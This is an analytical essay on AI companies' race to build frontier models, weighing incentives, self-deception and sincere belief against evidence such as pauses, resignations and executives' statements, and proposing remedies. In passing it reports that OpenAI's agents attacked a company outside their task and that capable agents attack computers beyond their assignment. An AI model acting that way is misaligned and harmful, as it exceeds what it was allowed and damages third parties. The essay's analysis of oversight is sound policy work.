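If race incentives fully explained the companies' behavior, they should have asked for common limits and done little alone. They did ask for common limits, and most of their own pauses followed accidents or overlapped with pauses elsewhere. Race incentives make it harder to explain why Anthropic held back Mythos, a powerful model, from February to June, before the summer's disclosures. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

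Even this is consistent with the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' version where teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be as careful as its margin over the second team allows. Anthropic gave up some of its lead for safety, much as its revised February policy suggested it would. Both a purely selfish leader that feared a disaster and a leader that cared about everybody would do the same.

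Self-interest alone would lead companies to hold back dangerous products and keep selling profitable ones. This fits the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra and the steady supply of new Claude models. It explains Anthropic's waiting period less easily, since the company could have used each new model from the first day without outsiders knowing. The best explanation based on self-interest is that Amodei wanted something to show legislators and could get it from a 14-day experiment with little sacrifice.

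The accidents should have changed the minds of people who had honestly underestimated the danger, and those whose estimates rose the most can be expected to leave. Amodei says that events over the summer changed his mind. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News.

Motivated reasoning would have shown more in how long the companies thought they needed to pause than in whether they paused. OpenAI judged in August that two weeks would be enough, then had to stop again in September. Anthropic settled on a delay that used up only part of a typical lead. Each company thought it needed about as much caution as it could exercise while staying competitive, which is suspicious. But a company that sincerely believed the world needed it near the front would also choose a delay it could survive.

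Sincere belief would be easier to recognise if a company gave up its lead when no accident or rival's pause had reduced the sacrifice. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos comes closest, but we have only Amodei's estimate of what the company gave up. We also have only his word for the November delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a set of models and moved on to the next stage. Another replied that a fake pause would tempt somebody inside to expose it. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider had seen the original schedule, but believes that something in it did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

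Anthropic will face a more informative choice in January. If its safeguards are still not good enough and OpenAI is training at full speed again, a further delay would hurt Anthropic much more than the first six weeks did. Embedded evaluators could tell the public whether the safeguards were ready, provided Anthropic lets them see enough to judge and publish what they find.

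## How to tell incentives, self-deception and honest belief apart

In September 2026, President Trump called talk of AI endangering humanity a hoax designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Chinese analysts told the state newspaper Global Times that American companies were using the same warnings to hold China back. These accusations attribute opposite motives to the people giving the warnings, but neither motive has any bearing on whether the warnings are true.

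Anyone can find a motive for any belief, which is a serious objection to explaining races by the racers' motives. People can accuse an AI developer of protecting his profits if he says the risk is small, and of advertising how powerful his product is if he says the risk is large. They can also accuse his critics of wanting donations and attention. An interest that accounts equally well for a statement and its opposite doesn't explain why someone made one rather than the other.

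### Checking the sum first

In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, says you "must show that a man is wrong" before you explain why. He called the habit of skipping the first step "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor. He gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Other people can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by doing the sum themselves, not by studying the man's wishes. It is worth asking what misled him only if he got the sum wrong. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that Bulverists think they have reasons for their beliefs while their opponents' beliefs only have causes.

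Lewis's rule works best for arguments that we can check. When we have to take somebody's word, their interests matter. If a car dealer says an engine is sound, we should remember that he wants to sell it, but if he opens the bonnet, we can look for ourselves. Outsiders mostly have to take the AI companies' word about models they have not released. David Sacks, the White House adviser who suspected the companies of regulatory capture, admitted this. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them, "I don't see what you see in the lab".

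We can also ask why people race without claiming that they are wrong. A physicist who was right that the atomic bomb would work might still have built it out of curiosity. A belief may be true even if someone adopted it because it suited them, so evidence of self-deception does not show that the racer is wrong about the risk.

### The charge of self-serving caution

Sacks made his accusation in a post on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes much of the post. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said this would earn them goodwill, but if they did not slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Global Times left out the condition and reported that he had called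 the proposal regulatory capture.

Sacks's test is flawed because a failure to slow down would not prove capture. The race models show that even a sincere company may do little alone. By his own account, slowing down would not prove sincerity either. He had written that it would be "simply good business", because customers want predictable models and the companies could face lawsuits over cyberattacks.

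He argued about the danger as well as the motive. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggests that fears of AI harming people are overblown and says that "this is becoming a panic". If he is right, slowing down would be a mistake no matter who proposed it.

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into a lasting barrier for others. The newspaper added that a company that truly wanted to slow down would act that way, and listed Anthropic's contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. These contracts show that Anthropic expects to grow, but it also needs computers to serve its existing customers and study safety.

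In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but complains that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. A careful developer who needed money to stay near the front of the race would also have sold shares.

A policy can benefit both the public and the people who propose it. A law requiring seat belts saves lives, even though companies that make them profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* asks who benefits from Amodei's proposals, but it is more useful to ask whether the public could get the same protection without giving Anthropic an advantage.

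Suppose a compulsory audit costs 10 million dollars a year. Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up with 5 million dollars could not. If the law exempted companies whose models were far behind the best, the public would lose little protection and Anthropic would lose most of the advantage the audit gives it. Anthropic's response to the exemption would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its support for the audit is.

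The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* also points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March. This weakens the case for regulatory capture, since companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. Opponents of regulation have interests too. According to the same column, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. They may have been right, but they also stood to gain from stopping it.

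### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Evidence helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose we think a leader who warns of danger is equally likely to be sincere or to want only publicity. She would give speeches about the danger in either case, so we learn nothing from a speech. But if 40 per cent of sincere leaders would delay a profitable model and only 10 per cent of publicity-seekers would, a delay raises the probability that she is sincere from 50 to 80 per cent. If she does not delay, the probability falls only to 40 per cent, because most sincere leaders would not have delayed either.

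The table shows what we would expect if each of the five explanations were true.

| | Race incentives | Self-interest | Motivated reasoning | Honest error and selection | Sincere belief that racing is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do racers pay a real cost for what they profess? | Little alone, more if rivals must pay too | Only if they expect to gain by it | Yes, until it threatens the project | Yes, but they see little need for caution | Yes, unless it would put them out of the race |
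| Do their private words match their public ones? | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they examine good and bad news equally? | Yes | Yes, in private | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do their beliefs shift when they gain or lose a stake? | No | No, but their conduct does | Yes | No | No |
| Does their conduct change if the rival falls away or agrees to stop? | Yes, they slow down | Only if the rival was the reason for hurrying | Little, because they find another reason to go on | Little, because they still think it safe | Yes, if they raced only to beat a careless rival |

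The columns for race incentives and sincere belief are very similar. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to see what a racer does when an equally careful rival is ahead. Someone who cares only about the outcome should be content to let the rival win, while someone who wants the prize would keep competing. OpenAI's promise to help such a rival could have provided this test, but the company has never acted on that promise.

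In mid-September, no company that supported Amodei's plan had named a model it would delay, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held something back, which at least partly met the challenge from Sacks and Global Times. Supporting a limit on everyone costs a company much less than holding back its own work. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so we can infer little about a company's motives from its support for such pacing.

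If companies talked about extinction to advertise their products, their leaders should sound more frightened in public than in private. Insiders mostly report the reverse. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but admit their fears in private, according to a Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

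Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg reportedly feared that lawmakers would think companies like his were endangering the world, which suggests he saw the warnings as bad for business. Emails and diaries from the time would be better evidence than these recollections.

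What people say in private can also reveal a sincere belief that most people would reject. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI from wiping out humanity as "speciesist". Someone who believed this could sincerely support racing to build AI without trying to do what is best for people.

**Equal scrutiny.** Outsiders can rarely see how a company treats its test results, but unequal treatment can let many more unsafe systems pass. Suppose a company tests 100 unsafe systems, and each test is wrong one time in ten. The company would pass 10 of them. If it repeated only the failed tests and accepted the new results, it would pass another 9, for a total of 19. If it repeated only the passed tests, it would pass just one. The company can pass more unsafe systems without falsifying anything, simply by being more suspicious of bad news. An evaluator could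 look for this by counting which results the staff chose to check again, but should compare results that were equally surprising, since a surprising result deserves a second look.

**A change of stake.** Altman said in June 2015, while helping to set up OpenAI, that AI "will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world". By November 2023 he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and his essay of September 2024 did not mention extinction. Obsolete, which traces this change, finds a milder one in Amodei's writing. We would expect this pattern from motivated reasoning, since both men had more to lose as their companies grew. But they may only have become more careful about what they said because investors and lawyers were listening, or they may have learned something reassuring. Both sounded more worried again in 2026, when their stakes were larger than ever, so their financial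 interests had not stopped them from taking in bad news.

One test is whether people keep racing after a rival drops out. The Manhattan Project is a partial example. Most of its scientists stayed after the threat of a German bomb had passed, though the war with Japan gave them another reason to stay. No leading AI company has dropped out of the race so far. Until one does, leaders could state exactly what they would do if a named rival stopped, so that outsiders could later compare their answers with their conduct.

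### What people who leave can tell us

Coxon gave up the chance of Anthropic shares as well as his salary. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left the company after four months, two months before he would have been entitled to any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and had presumably received their shares first, so leaving probably cost them less.

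His account is also more believable because some of it does not support his case. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do under more pressure. A determined sceptic could still find a motive, since his announcement had more than 115 million views and made him famous.

Coxon's case is good evidence that at least one insider would give up money for his beliefs, but weak evidence that money had been distorting them. He became alarmed while he still expected to receive the shares, and gave them up for that reason. To learn whether a stake affects beliefs, we would need people who lost one for an unrelated reason. Laid-off employees might qualify, but some would have a grudge. If a takeover replaced everyone's shares with cash, researchers could compare the staff's estimates of the risk before and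 after.

People who resign in protest are also a selected group. At one company with 1,000 employees, 50 might think that their work could kill everyone, while at another of the same size, 500 might. If one in 50 of these worried people resigned and spoke out, the public would hear from one person at the first company and ten at the second. They would all give the same warning, and none would represent the colleagues who were not worried. The number of resignations is some evidence of how many employees are worried, but it also depends on how many can afford to leave.

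People who leave an AI company over safety may not rate the risk any higher than some colleagues who stay. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports the exchange in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not resign. According to Business Standard, Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before with a narrower complaint, that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

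Coxon blamed different causes at the two companies where he had worked. In the thread that Yeniçağ translated, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the danger. In his view, people at Anthropic understood it but thought that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, Anthropic's staff would learn nothing new from a warning that made people at OpenAI grasp the danger.

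### Matching remedies to causes

If race incentives are the cause, rules that bind every racer can remove the reason to hurry, and liability can make each racer pay for harm to others. Sacks thinks existing product liability law already does much of this. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim does not have to prove the maker was careless. Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, and he also wants regulation.

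Liability has limits even if the diagnosis is right. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that was not an OpenAI customer, so losing customers would not fully penalize OpenAI for the harm, as The New Indian Express argues against Sacks. Courts also act only after the harm is done, and nobody can insure the world against a catastrophe.

If racers underestimate the risk, whether through self-deception or honest error, liability will deter them too little. If a company would owe 1 billion dollars for an accident that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, its expected cost is 100 million dollars. But if its leaders think the chance is 1 per cent, they will treat the cost as only 10 million. A binding speed limit would restrain them whatever they believed. However, self-interested companies that write the limit may make sure it mainly restrains their competitors, and a limit that binds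 only careful companies will let careless ones take the lead.

A company can counter self-interest by changing what its leaders and staff stand to gain. It could pay them in cash instead of shares, or give control to people who own no shares. It could also let researchers keep their shares if they resigned over safety. That would make it easier to speak out, though a resignation would then be weaker evidence of sincerity. These measures do little about the desire for status or power. They would also fail if the real cause was fear of rivals, because directors with no money at stake might still hurry to beat a company they considered reckless. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit, and its founders still wanted to get ahead of Google.

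Outside evaluators are a better remedy for self-deception, if they do not come to share the company's hopes. Karpf asks who will pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the regulator. Governments could copy this arrangement by charging every AI company a fee and choosing the evaluators themselves.

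Companies can also decide, before they train a model, which test results would make them stop. Because they don't yet know the results, they have less reason to choose a convenient standard. But someone else has to enforce the decision, because a company can change conditions it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

If the leaders already know the risk and accept it, whether from self-interest or because they fear their rivals more, evaluators will achieve little unless they have the power to publish what they find or to stop the work.

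Racers can correct honest errors by pooling their judgement. Business Standard describes Musk's proposal that AI companies let competitors check their models for dangers before release. Hassabis has suggested an industry-wide body to test the most advanced models. Either arrangement could catch mistakes that one company had missed. But people who build AI are probably more hopeful about it than people who decided not to build it, so the reviewers should include some people from the second group. Competitors may also judge too harshly, because they gain when a rival's model is delayed. If the problem is race incentives rather than honest error, a company may release a model even when everyone agrees that it is dangerous.

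Sincere disagreement calls for better evidence. Hubinger and Sacks could each say in advance how often they expect more capable agents to attack computers outside their assigned task, and see who was closer. Since Sacks cannot see what the laboratories see, the companies could start by publishing more of it. Evidence will not settle a dispute about how much the lives of future people matter, and it will not stop a racer who already knows the danger and is willing to let others bear it. It also takes time to collect, and people who want to keep racing can always say there is not yet enough.
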